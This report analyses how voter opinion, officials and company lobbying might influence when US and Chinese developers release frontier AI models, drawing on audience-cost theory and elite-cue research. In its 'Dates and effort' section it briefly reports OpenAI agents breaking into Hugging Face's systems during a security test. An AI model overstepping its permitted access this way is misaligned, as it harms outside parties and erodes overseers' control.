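# Domestic political pressure and the timing of AI releases in international competition

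## How public opinion could reach a release date

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build such models, and each company decides when outsiders can start using a new one. Donald Trump has said that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 43% of Americans called it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in developing AI. It is much less clear whether political and public opinion of this kind ever changes a model's release date, or how hard its developer works to beat a foreign rival.

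The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Because these are companies rather than state laboratories, a politician who wants a different release date has to get a company to change it.

### Dates and effort

The release date is the day a model becomes available outside its developer. Racing effort is the money, computing power and staff that a developer devotes to speed, plus the testing it gives up to move faster. In practice, either can easily change without the other, even though a company in a hurry presumably spends more and releases sooner.

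OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after a delay that followed a security incident. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a security test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It paused larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the big one on August 28, six days before Astra reached its first customers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the administration of its plans voluntarily. If that account is right, neither voters nor officials caused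 the delay.

Companies can also increase their effort without releasing anything. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. A company that kept such models to itself might be racing as hard as it could, but its release dates would not show that effort.

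Racing effort is much harder to study than release dates, which anyone can look up, because evidence about effort tends to come from the companies or from people in dispute with them. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* covers a lawsuit in which California accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A court has yet to weigh that allegation, and even if it is true, it doesn't establish whether OpenAI was racing a rival in China or a local one.

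### The stages of a release

A model goes through five stages on its way to the public: training, internal use, testing, limited release and general release. The stages don't always happen strictly in that order.

Training a model takes weeks or months and huge amounts of data and computing power. Internal use can begin before training has finished. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. At this stage the system is already doing useful work, but outsiders get no signal that it exists. Release can come much later. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public saw it. In a May 2026 version of the text, he adds that Anthropic's staff used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6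 while its late-stage training was still under way.

Testing overlaps with both. The developer's own staff, outside firms and sometimes government testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards. If the interval between a working model and its release is long, pressure can change the release date a lot. A developer could release a model months earlier by shortening that interval, without training anything faster.

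In a staged release, the developer begins with selected customers and widens access later, so there are two dates to record. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI announced a limited preview of the earlier GPT-5.6 on June 26 and promised general release within weeks. Some models never leave the limited stage. Pressure may delay one date without affecting the other.

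Many Chinese developers and some American ones publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. These releases often skip the limited stage. Nobody can recall a model released this way, whereas a company can switch off a model it keeps on its own servers.

### From an opinion to a date

Any claim that the public moved a release has to complete a chain of five links:

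1. People hold a preference, such as wanting their country to lead in AI.
2. The preference has enough salience to matter to a politician. Salience is how much weight an issue has when people vote, as distinct from what they think about it.
3. The politician has a lever, meaning some power over something the developer needs or fears.
4. The developer responds to it.
5. The date or the effort ends up different from what it would otherwise have been.

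The Pew figure is evidence about the first link only. Respondents said how important American leadership was, but not whether they would base their vote on it or how much testing they would give up to get it.

The chain starts with the domestic audience, the people at home who can reward or punish a leader. In a democracy, these are voters, party members and donors. In an autocracy, they are mostly other members of the elite, so the same chain can exist in China but start with far fewer people.

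Pressure from officials is different from public opinion. An official can press a developer because of an intelligence briefing, a personal conviction or a phone call from an executive, with no voter involved. In May 2026, Trump postponed signing an executive order on the review of new models because, he told reporters, it "gets in the way" and the United States was "leading China" (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). His argument sounded like popular nationalism, but the people who reportedly pressed it were insiders. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

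Voters may still have played a part, because a politician may act on what he expects them to think later, before any poll has picked it up. Such influence leaves few traces, so the best one can do is look for evidence that would distinguish it from officials acting for their own reasons. If voters are behind a decision, it should track elections and public attention to the issue, and politicians with more to lose should act sooner. A decision officials made for their own reasons should instead follow briefings, incidents and lobbying, regardless of the polls.

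The developer's own motives form a third category. A company may hurry a release because it wants revenue or fears a competitor, or delay one because the model is not safe to sell. It may then describe either choice in patriotic language.

### The levers

Governments have six main ways of acting on a developer. Most of them can move a date in both directions.

| Lever | How it can bring a date forward | How it can put a date back |
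|---|---|---|
| Procurement | A large contract rewards the developer that is ready first | A ban or a strict condition removes a customer, or makes extra work necessary before a sale |
| Export controls | Looser rules let a developer launch at home and abroad at once | Limits on foreign access can force a developer to hold or withdraw a model; limits on chips slow a foreign rival's training |
| Testing requests | A shorter review, or none, frees the days it would have taken | A review adds days before release |
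| Permits and electricity | Faster approval of data centres and power lines gives later models more computing power | Refusals and slow grid connections hold up training |
| Subsidies | Cheaper computing raises effort, and later models may arrive sooner | Conditions on the money can require more testing |
| Public praise or attack | Praise for being first makes an early launch worth more | An attack over safety makes a cautious launch look wiser |

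Export controls and procurement differ greatly in speed and force. Export controls can act within days. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its Fable 5 model offline three days after launch, according to Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026). Procurement has less force, at least over a company with many other customers. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of GPT-6 Astra's release, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But a ban on military purchases leaves the developer free to sell to everyone else whenever it likes.

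Testing requests affect release dates most directly. The order that Trump eventually signed, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Those 30 days therefore fall before the limited release, not just before the general one. The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence. The bargaining in Washington was about how far a release date could move. One earlier version had a review of up to 90 days, and some companies wanted something closer to 14.

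A government can also intervene in tests run by another country. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that the White House wanted American systems secured before companies shared new models with partners abroad. Such a request could change a release date only if the developer had planned to wait for the British results.

A request for testing has little effect, however, if there are no staff to carry it out. The federal centre that assesses new models has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' November report, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Voters also cannot easily see what happens there. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models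 remains hidden*. Voters can hardly punish a politician for a review that is too long or too short if they do not know its terms.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers permits and electricity, according to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). These measures work slowly, and a data centre approved today does nothing to speed up the release of a model that has already finished training. Subsidies have the same limitation. Public praise and attacks cost no money and take effect at once, though the size of the effect is hard to judge. When the administration began to restrict new models, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Sacks recalled Trump's declaration of a global AI race and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." Sacks was using the race frame, which describes AI development as a contest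 that one nation will win, to argue against the government's own delays.

A government can stop a release with a letter, but it cannot make an unfinished model ready by ordering a company to release it. Over a few weeks, political pressure can speed up a release mostly by removing delays, many of which the government itself imposed. Voters who want a slower pace may therefore need fewer steps to affect a release date than voters who want a faster one.

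### An invented case

Suppose a developer plans the general release of a model for March 1. In December, a company in a rival country releases a better one, and a poll finds that 60% of voters want their own country to regain the lead. Newspapers predict that the developer will hurry, but any of the steps between public opinion and the release date can fail.

Voters who say they want the model released in February may not have a settled view. Asked a second question, the same voters may say they want it tested for as long as it takes. Or they may really want the February release but rank AI far below prices and hospitals, so a senator loses nothing by ignoring their preference.

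Even if the release date matters politically and the president wants the model out by February 1, she may have no way to get it released in time. She can speed up the permit for a power station, but the station won't open for three years. She can waive the government's 30-day review, but that brings the release forward only if the developer was going to wait for the review.

Suppose it was, and she waives it. The developer may still not respond, because its own testers have found a fault that will take until March to repair. Or it may praise the president and hire 200 engineers for the next model, but still release this one on March 1 as planned. In that second case, public opinion has increased racing effort without changing the release date.

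Finally, the model might come out on February 1 after all and be well received, even though the developer had already picked that day in November because a competitor in the same city was about to launch. Every link between public opinion and the release date would appear to hold, but the developer would have chosen the same date anyway. This failure is the hardest to detect from outside because the outcome is the same as if public opinion had determined the date.

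### Five rival views

People who write about AI and international competition disagree about which parts of this chain do any work. Their positions come down to five:

- Voters push leaders to race: leaders expect punishment at home if the country falls behind a foreign rival, so they press developers to go faster.
- Companies and officials create the demand: the public's wish to win comes largely from people who already wanted speed, money or lighter rules and used the race frame to get them.
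- Voters hold developers back: most people care more about safety, jobs and control than about winning, and politicians who listen to them slow releases down.
- Rivalry between companies sets the dates: developers time their releases against one another, for customers, investors and staff, and would do much the same if no foreign rival existed.
- Fear between states is enough: each government pushes for speed because it cannot be sure what the other will do with a lead, whatever its own public thinks.

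## The view that leaders race because voters punish falling behind

Voters could have two reasons to punish a leader for falling behind in AI. They might resent losing ground to a foreign rival, whatever the leader had said beforehand, or they might object that the leader promised to win and then slowed down. Either reaction would give a president an incentive to press developers for speed. A president can avoid punishment for a broken promise by never making the promise, but that won't protect her if voters resent the loss itself.

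International relations theorists have written mostly about the penalty leaders face for breaking promises. They call it an audience cost, meaning the support a leader loses at home when she publicly commits to act against a rival and then backs down. If audience costs are large, a leader may keep racing because she promised to, even after she comes to think a pause would be wiser.

### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

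The idea comes from James Fearon, a political scientist who wanted to know how hostile governments learn what the other side will really fight for. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides pay to stay in and the first to quit loses. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. The argument runs as follows:

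1. Two governments want the same thing, and neither knows how much the other would risk for it. Both have reason to exaggerate, so private assurances are worth little.
2. One leader makes a public threat or moves troops, and people at home now expect her to follow through.
3. If she backs down, she loses the thing in dispute, as she would have if she had conceded at the start. She also pays an audience cost for the retreat.
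4. The audience cost grows as the public confrontation goes on. Eventually she may prefer fighting to retreating.
5. Her opponent can see her position. A bluffer would have avoided so much exposure, so he concludes that she is serious and gives way if that costs him less than a war.

Sometimes both leaders pass the point of no return before either has learned enough about the other. They may then fight a war over something that neither thought worth one at first.

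In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both leaders took it into account before they entered. Fearon expected democracies to have the stronger audiences, but that was a working hypothesis and not a result of the model, as Slantchev (2012) points out in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*. Autocrats, including China's leaders, may face audience costs too.

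Fearon also assumed the penalty without explaining why voters would impose it. He suggested that a leader's political opponents would deplore the country's loss of credibility or honour. Other theorists have proposed that voters take a dropped threat as a sign of incompetence.

A leader might even welcome audience costs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated these costs for each country from a model of repeated disputes and found that higher costs encourage a country to start a dispute. Its leader knows that she will find it hard to back down later, and she expects the opponent to know this too. If AI worked the same way, a president might talk about winning the race in order to commit herself to it.

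### A president who would gain by pausing

Suppose testers find a fault in a new generation of models, and a president can order a six-month pause in training. She measures every outcome in points of support at the next election. The numbers that follow are invented.

If training continues, the leader gains 10 points from her country's lead, but there is a 20% chance of an accident that would lose her 50. She expects 10 − (0.20 × 50) = 0. If she orders the pause, the smaller lead earns her only 4 points, but the chance of an accident falls to 2%. She expects 4 − (0.02 × 50) = 3, so she would do better to pause.

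Now suppose she has spent months promising that her country will win the AI race and will not slow down. Voters will take 5 points from her if she breaks her word. Pausing is now worth 3 − 5 = −2, while continuing is still worth 0, so she continues, even though the technology, the rival and the chance of an accident are the same as before.

| Situation | Audience cost of pausing | Value of continuing | Value of pausing | Her choice |
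|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | 0 | 3 | Pause |
| A passing remark about winning | 2 | 0 | 1 | Pause |
| A promise repeated for months | 5 | 0 | −2 | Continue |
| The same promise, but voters half accept her reason for pausing | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Pause |

The promise raises the risk of an accident she will accept before pausing. If *a* is the audience cost and *p* is the chance of an accident when training continues, she pauses only when 3 − *a* is greater than 10 − 50*p*, which means *p* must exceed (7 + *a*)/50. That threshold is 14% if she has made no promise and 24% if the audience cost is 5. Each extra point of audience cost raises it by two percentage points.

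The case has the same basic structure as the threat game in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009), where a single parameter represents the penalty for backing down. The result depends on how large that penalty is, and at 2 points the president's promise would change nothing.

### Bargaining at two tables

A president could also seek a joint pause with the rival, but she would then have to satisfy both a foreign government and her own supporters. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) calls this a two-level game. The leader bargains with foreign counterparts while also bargaining with legislators, parties and interest groups at home, who can refuse to ratify what she brings back. A government's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of foreign agreements that would win enough support at home. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

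Suppose the president's supporters would accept a joint pause of up to six months. The rival's leadership is behind and wants time to catch up, so it will accept no less than four months. The two sides can agree on anything between four and six months. But once the president has promised to win, her supporters will accept three months at most. The talks then fail, even if both leaders would privately prefer a five-month pause to none.

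A small win-set can also help a leader. If the promise had cut her limit only to four months, she could have truthfully told the other side that her party wouldn't accept a longer pause, and she would have got exactly four months. But making a promise is risky because she can't judge in advance how much it will shrink the range of deals her supporters will accept.

Putnam also saw that foreign bargaining could ease domestic political constraints. His main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where governments adopted policies that a faction in each already wanted but could not have pushed through without foreign pressure. A president who wants a pause could use a rival's concession in the same way. In the invented numbers above, a joint pause would preserve her country's lead, so she would keep the full 10 points. After subtracting 1 for the remaining accident risk and 5 for the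 broken promise, she would have 4, which is better than continuing. The audience cost that stops her from pausing alone would therefore not prevent a joint pause, provided she trusted the rival to keep its side.

### What the survey experiments found

Most of the direct evidence for audience costs comes from surveys about invented crises. In the best known, *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007), American adults read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to push the invaders out by force but sends no troops. The invader wins in both versions, so a difference in approval between the two groups of readers must come from the empty threat.

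Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who had made the threat. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, they tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence, much as the theory predicts.

A president deciding whether to back down has to compare the 16-point penalty with the approval he would lose by going ahead. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) therefore measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war, in two large survey experiments. It found that audience costs can be big enough for a president to prefer a war he will not win. This is the strongest evidence for this view of AI, because political pressure that can lead a president to prefer such a war can presumably also lead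 him to favor a risky training run.

One weakness in Tomz's comparison is that the president who backs down has both threatened force and broken his word, while the president who stays out has done neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separate the penalties for these two acts in *Decomposing Audience Costs*. An inconsistency cost is the penalty for saying one thing and doing another, and a belligerence cost is the penalty for threatening force at all, even if the leader carries out the threat. The paper's results suggest that earlier experiments overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on who the leader's supporters are.

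Only the inconsistency cost, voters' disapproval of a broken promise, can keep a race going. By the time a president considers a pause, she has already made her promise, and voters who disliked the talk of winning already think less of her. Pausing won't add to that loss and might win some of them back. If, for example, 6 of Tomz's 16 points came from dislike of the threat itself, only the other 10 would discourage a leader from backing down.

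Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, found that presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it also lost support, but less than presidents who dropped a threat. If the same held for AI, a leader who promised caution and then sped up would lose less support than one who promised speed and then paused. This would give leaders an incentive to race even if voters valued consistency for its own sake.

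Other experiments suggest that a leader can avoid much of the penalty by explaining her retreat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested reactions to presidents who justified backing down by pointing to new information. In a 2009 draft of their 2012 study, they reported that when a president can shape how the public sees the crisis, "audience costs shrink dramatically". In *Is There a Trump Effect* (2019), Evers, Fisher and Schaaf describe an experiment they ran during the 2016 presidential transition. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump about equally for dropping a threat, but the penalty shrank when he said that backing down was in America's interest.

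Voters may care less about whether a leader keeps her word than about whether she seems competent. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, summarises a study its author did with Nicholas Sambanis. They found that people judge leaders more by their perceived competence than by how well they protect the country's reputation, and that earlier research had overestimated audience costs as a result. In an AI race, a leader might look incompetent if she pauses and a rival overtakes, but also if an accident happens that testers had warned about.

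### What leaders did in real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) question whether Tomz's survey experiment reflects real crises. Its respondents had just read that the president broke his word, with nothing else competing for their attention, but news coverage rarely presents a retreat so starkly. Snyder and Borghard instead examined crises since 1945, deliberately choosing cases that should have been easy for the theory, with fairly clear threats and an attentive public. Even in these cases, they found hardly any sign that audience costs affected what happened.

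Leaders seldom made threats they couldn't back out of. They warned of unspecified grave consequences, and when they backed down they could claim that the threat had never covered the case at hand. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched earlier statements. Bill Clinton, for example, threatened to invade Haiti in 1994 when only 31% of Americans supported intervention, so invading was riskier for him than backing down. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that wanted a softer policy punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

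The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 seems to support the theory. On September 4, John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that it had, he told his advisers he should have said that "we don't care". His Treasury secretary warned in a note that letting the missiles stay could give Republicans the House. Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed that the president would have been impeached if he had done nothing.

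Before learning of the missiles, 70% of the public already wanted tougher action against Cuba. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that Kennedy's September warning was a response to domestic politics. In Snyder and Borghard's reading, a hawkish public prompted the warning and would have punished Kennedy for weakness whether or not he had issued it.

This matters a great deal for AI because it separates punishment for going back on a promise from punishment for losing. Cuba is weak evidence that a president was trapped by his own words, but fairly good evidence that he feared voters who couldn't stand to lose. In the invented example, the drop from 10 points to 4 when the lead shrinks already reflects that fear. If the public were as hawkish about AI as Americans were about Cuba, the drop would be much larger, and the president would keep racing even if he had promised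 nothing. Snyder and Borghard's criticism therefore does little to weaken the simpler claim that voters punish losing, though it does mean that the claim depends on what voters already want.

Voters who punish falling behind may have got their views from the leader. In 1959 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his government's correspondence with China over their disputed border and described China as a bully. He reportedly said later that he would lose office if he gave up territory. But the Indian public had learned of the dispute from his government, and assumed from its statements that India would win a war. Nehru had also wanted a hard line throughout. If a president tells voters that the country must win in AI and then cites their demand to win, the demand is real, but she at least partly created it.

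Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions over a longer period in *Audience Costs* (2012). He studied great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. The crises run from the "War-in-Sight" crisis of 1875 to Berlin and Cuba in 1958–62, according to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*. Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders mostly avoid commitments that would make it hard to back down, that their opponents take little notice when they do make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

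Slantchev agrees that other factors often matter more, but doubts that the rest of the criticism is coherent. He asks why leaders take such care to avoid public commitments if those commitments don't bind them. Some of Trachtenberg's own cases also show leaders who did lose their freedom of action. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a dispute between Britain and France over the upper Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published diplomatic documents. He probably hoped to calm opinion, but the outcry was so fierce that he could no longer make even minor concessions. In 1911 the German foreign secretary stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage at home when it settled for less than people expected.

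Defenders of the theory also reply that if audience costs are large, leaders will foresee them and never back down, so historians will find few leaders whom voters punished. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco note that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. The reply is logically sound, but Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders sometimes do back down, and that researchers can study what happens to them. They cite Suez in 1956, when Britain issued a clear ultimatum and made a show of force before withdrawing, as a case in which voters did not punish the retreat.

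Audience costs probably exist, but they are usually too small or too easy to avoid to determine what a leader does. Voters who already want a hard line constrain leaders more.

### From a crisis to an AI race

All the experiments and cases above concern military force. Applying them to AI requires a public commitment, and the usual language about racing is a weak one. Trump's phrase about "a race to achieve global dominance" includes no date and no measure of success. A president who delayed a model could still say that the country was ahead in chips, revenue or users. A promise that the government would never hold back an American model for testing would bind her much more tightly, because a single delay would break it.

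Trump's behaviour in 2026 suggests that the commitment is loose. He cited America's lead over China to justify postponing his order on model reviews. He could have cited the same lead when he later signed a scaled-back version, since a country that is ahead risks less by spending a few weeks on testing. Some of his technology allies criticised the restrictions that followed, but that is not evidence that voters minded.

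A president also doesn't release the models. If a developer delays one for its own reasons, as OpenAI apparently did with Astra, the president hasn't broken a promise. Voters might still blame her for losing ground, but she would face an audience cost only if she had ordered the delay or had promised to prevent one.

A president who has made a clear commitment needs an acceptable reason to break it. A safety finding is in some ways ideal. Ronald Reagan's administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that it had been wrong to believe the Soviet Union was sending fighter aircraft there. A president could similarly say that when she promised to win, testers had not yet discovered what the new model could do.

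Voters would have to believe the president, however, and few of them can judge a test of an AI model. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) models how citizens learn whether a policy is good. Leaders and opposition politicians both have reasons to mislead them, while the media are independent but make mistakes and may be biased. On this account, a president who cites a secret test on her own authority gets little protection from voters. She gets more if the opposition agrees with her, or if the developer itself says that its model isn't ready, because a company that admits this gives up sales.

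Public incidents are easier to use than laboratory results. In the Hugging Face break-in, an outside company suffered the damage and could confirm it. A test score might have to be kept secret to avoid helping attackers.

A finding might also not count as new, because AI companies and researchers have warned for years that their systems could be dangerous. An opponent could reasonably ask why the president promised to win if she knew about the risk. Her best answer would be that the danger was more specific or more severe than anyone had told her. New information can also favour speed, since a president who had promised caution can cite a rival's surprisingly strong model as her reason for dropping the promise.

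An AI race also lacks the decisive moment in Fearon's model, where a confrontation builds in public until one side attacks or backs down. A leader can slow down in small steps, such as adding two weeks to a review or letting a permit wait, and many of these steps never reach the newspapers. She can also resume later, whereas a government that surrenders a disputed territory may never get it back. Most promises to win at AI are commitments made well in advance. Snyder and Borghard explicitly confine their analysis to threats made during a crisis, and say that writers on audience costs generally do the same and leave aside such early commitments.

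The rival's choices also differ. In Fearon's model, the opponent can end the crisis by giving way, so a leader gains something by making it harder for herself to back down. It is unclear what giving way would mean in AI. Chinese developers are unlikely to stop training models because an American president has promised to beat them, and the promise may make it harder for China's leaders to slow down without looking weak. According to Slantchev, one of the theory's premises is that a threat must not make conceding worse for the opponent. If promises to win violate that premise, both leaders can end up committed to racing without either getting the concession that would have justified the risk.

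A long contest gives voters more chances to punish a leader, because it can run through several elections and she may repeat her promise in each. It also contains short periods that resemble a crisis, such as the weeks after a rival unveils something better. Britain's naval scare of 1909 and the reaction to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 are examples. A president already under attack for letting the rival catch up would find it hardest to order a pause in those weeks. The best evidence that audience costs affect the timing of an AI release would be a private record from such a period, showing that a leader wanted a delay but rejected it because of what she had promised.

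## The view that companies and officials create the demand to race

When a president is afraid to pause because voters want to win, companies and her own officials may have helped create that demand. People who hold this view look first at who gains from describing AI as a race. Developers get lighter rules and cheaper electricity, defence contractors get orders, and politicians get a simple story with a foreign opponent. These groups warn that China will win unless America hurries, and once the warning has alarmed the public, they cite that alarm as a reason to hurry.

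Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, made an often-cited version of the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He examined the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to gain lasting dominance. He concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). His claim is fairly narrow, because it would hold even if China were competing hard in AI, as long as it was not racing for superintelligence.

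If this view is correct, a president who says the public won't let her slow down is actually under pressure from a much smaller group, and that pressure could fade quickly if the group's interests changed.

### Coalitions and national myths

The political scientist Jack Snyder worked out how a few groups can sell a whole country on a contest, long before modern AI. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), he asked why great powers so often expand past the point where expansion pays, and so provoke other countries to combine against them. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

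1. A few groups, such as shipbuilders, colonial traders or a branch of the military, gain a lot from expansion. The cost is spread thinly over taxpayers, who hardly notice it.
2. No group is strong enough to get its way alone, so they trade support, which political scientists call logrolling. Each gets the programme it cares about most and puts up with the others'.
3. The combined programme is larger than any single group wanted, and it antagonises more countries.
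4. The groups can't defend it in public as a bargain among themselves, so they present it as national security. Snyder calls their justifications myths. Typical ones are that conquest makes a country safer, that one small loss will set off a chain of larger ones, and that whoever moves first wins.
5. Later leaders grow up with the myths and believe them, or find that they can't drop them without losing support. Snyder calls this blowback.

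Germany before 1914 is one of his main cases. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia, while heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Their coalition's programme antagonised both countries at once, though few Germans had set out to do that. The coalition's members then told the public that jealous neighbours were encircling Germany.

The theory applies fairly easily to AI. One company wants military contracts, another wants faster permits for data centres, and an investor wants no state regulation. Each can tolerate what the others want, and all of them can justify their requests as ways of "beating China". *Myths of Empire* would predict more racing effort in total than any one of them would have chosen. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives Stargate as an example of what this framing can justify. Stargate is a $500 billion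 infrastructure project that technology companies back and Trump has endorsed.

However, logrolling works only if the groups' demands are compatible, and on trade they aren't. Nick Srnicek, whose argument Public Seminar (2026) describes, sees rival factions where Snyder would look for a coalition. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, wants open trade. OpenAI and similar start-ups depend more on a nationalist vision of technology and want to restrict foreign access. Both need the government's support, but it can't both allow and block the sale of the same chip to China. Phenomenal World (2025) similarly attributes Washington's recent turn towards exporting American AI to technology companies, which it argues had reached the limit of what they could earn from chip controls. It draws on John A. Hobson, who blamed financiers and industrialists for imperialism around 1900.

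Snyder also expected democracies to correct themselves better than Germany did, because taxpayers can vote and newspapers can check the myths. Voters and newspapers help less with AI than they might, because developers know far more about their models than any voter or reporter does, and few Americans can judge what China's leaders intend.

### Elite cues

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, company or commentator that people use to form an opinion. Few people have time to study Chinese AI policy, so most adopt the view of someone they trust. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely hear the most cues and accept those that fit their existing loyalties. Attentive people in both parties therefore shift their opinions in the same direction when their leaders agree, and divide along party lines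 when their leaders disagree.

American politicians of both parties describe China as a rival in AI. On Zaller's account, the wish to lead should therefore be common among both Democrats and Republicans, and strongest among people who read the most news. But voters may not be the source of the demand to race. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how leading AI companies moved within about two years from talk of shared benefits to talk of rivalry between nations. She calls this change securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures look legitimate. Securitisation succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it, and Werner identifies that audience as the American national security and regulatory establishment.

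If she is right, companies can persuade officials directly, without persuading the public, and either the companies or the officials can mention voters afterwards. So evidence that companies persuaded Washington, which is what most of the evidence is about, does not show that they persuaded the country.

### How the race frame spread

Ó hÉigeartaigh explored the story's origins further in a 2026 paper with Liu, Snell and Hashim, which treats technology companies and investors as power brokers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of the paper's co-authors, draws much of its material from it. The article dates American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The story therefore began with a real Chinese document, though American companies soon used it. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence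 officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do.) One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

The distinction between companies and officials then became less clear. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that the United States would probably lose its lead within a decade, and asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt and its director continued the work through a privately funded successor.

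The Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on China's access to advanced chips fit the theory of narrow interests less well. Transformer traces the controls partly to researchers and officials who worried about catastrophic risks from AI, several of them from organisations funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Many of these people had no obvious contract to win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a shift in those years from preventing anyone from misusing AI to preventing China in particular from getting ahead.

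Under Trump, officials still spoke of a race with China, but chip policy nearly reversed. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that the world would run on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips. Anthropic also spoke of staying ahead of China but still wanted tighter chip controls. Since officials have used the idea of a race to justify both withholding chips and selling them, it can't explain much about which policy they choose. It more consistently puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes to slow an American company down.

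### Lobbying that invokes China

Technology companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation before ChatGPT was released. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has collected cases from competition and privacy law. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 an industry group that included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling four competition bills a risk to national security. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or had links to.

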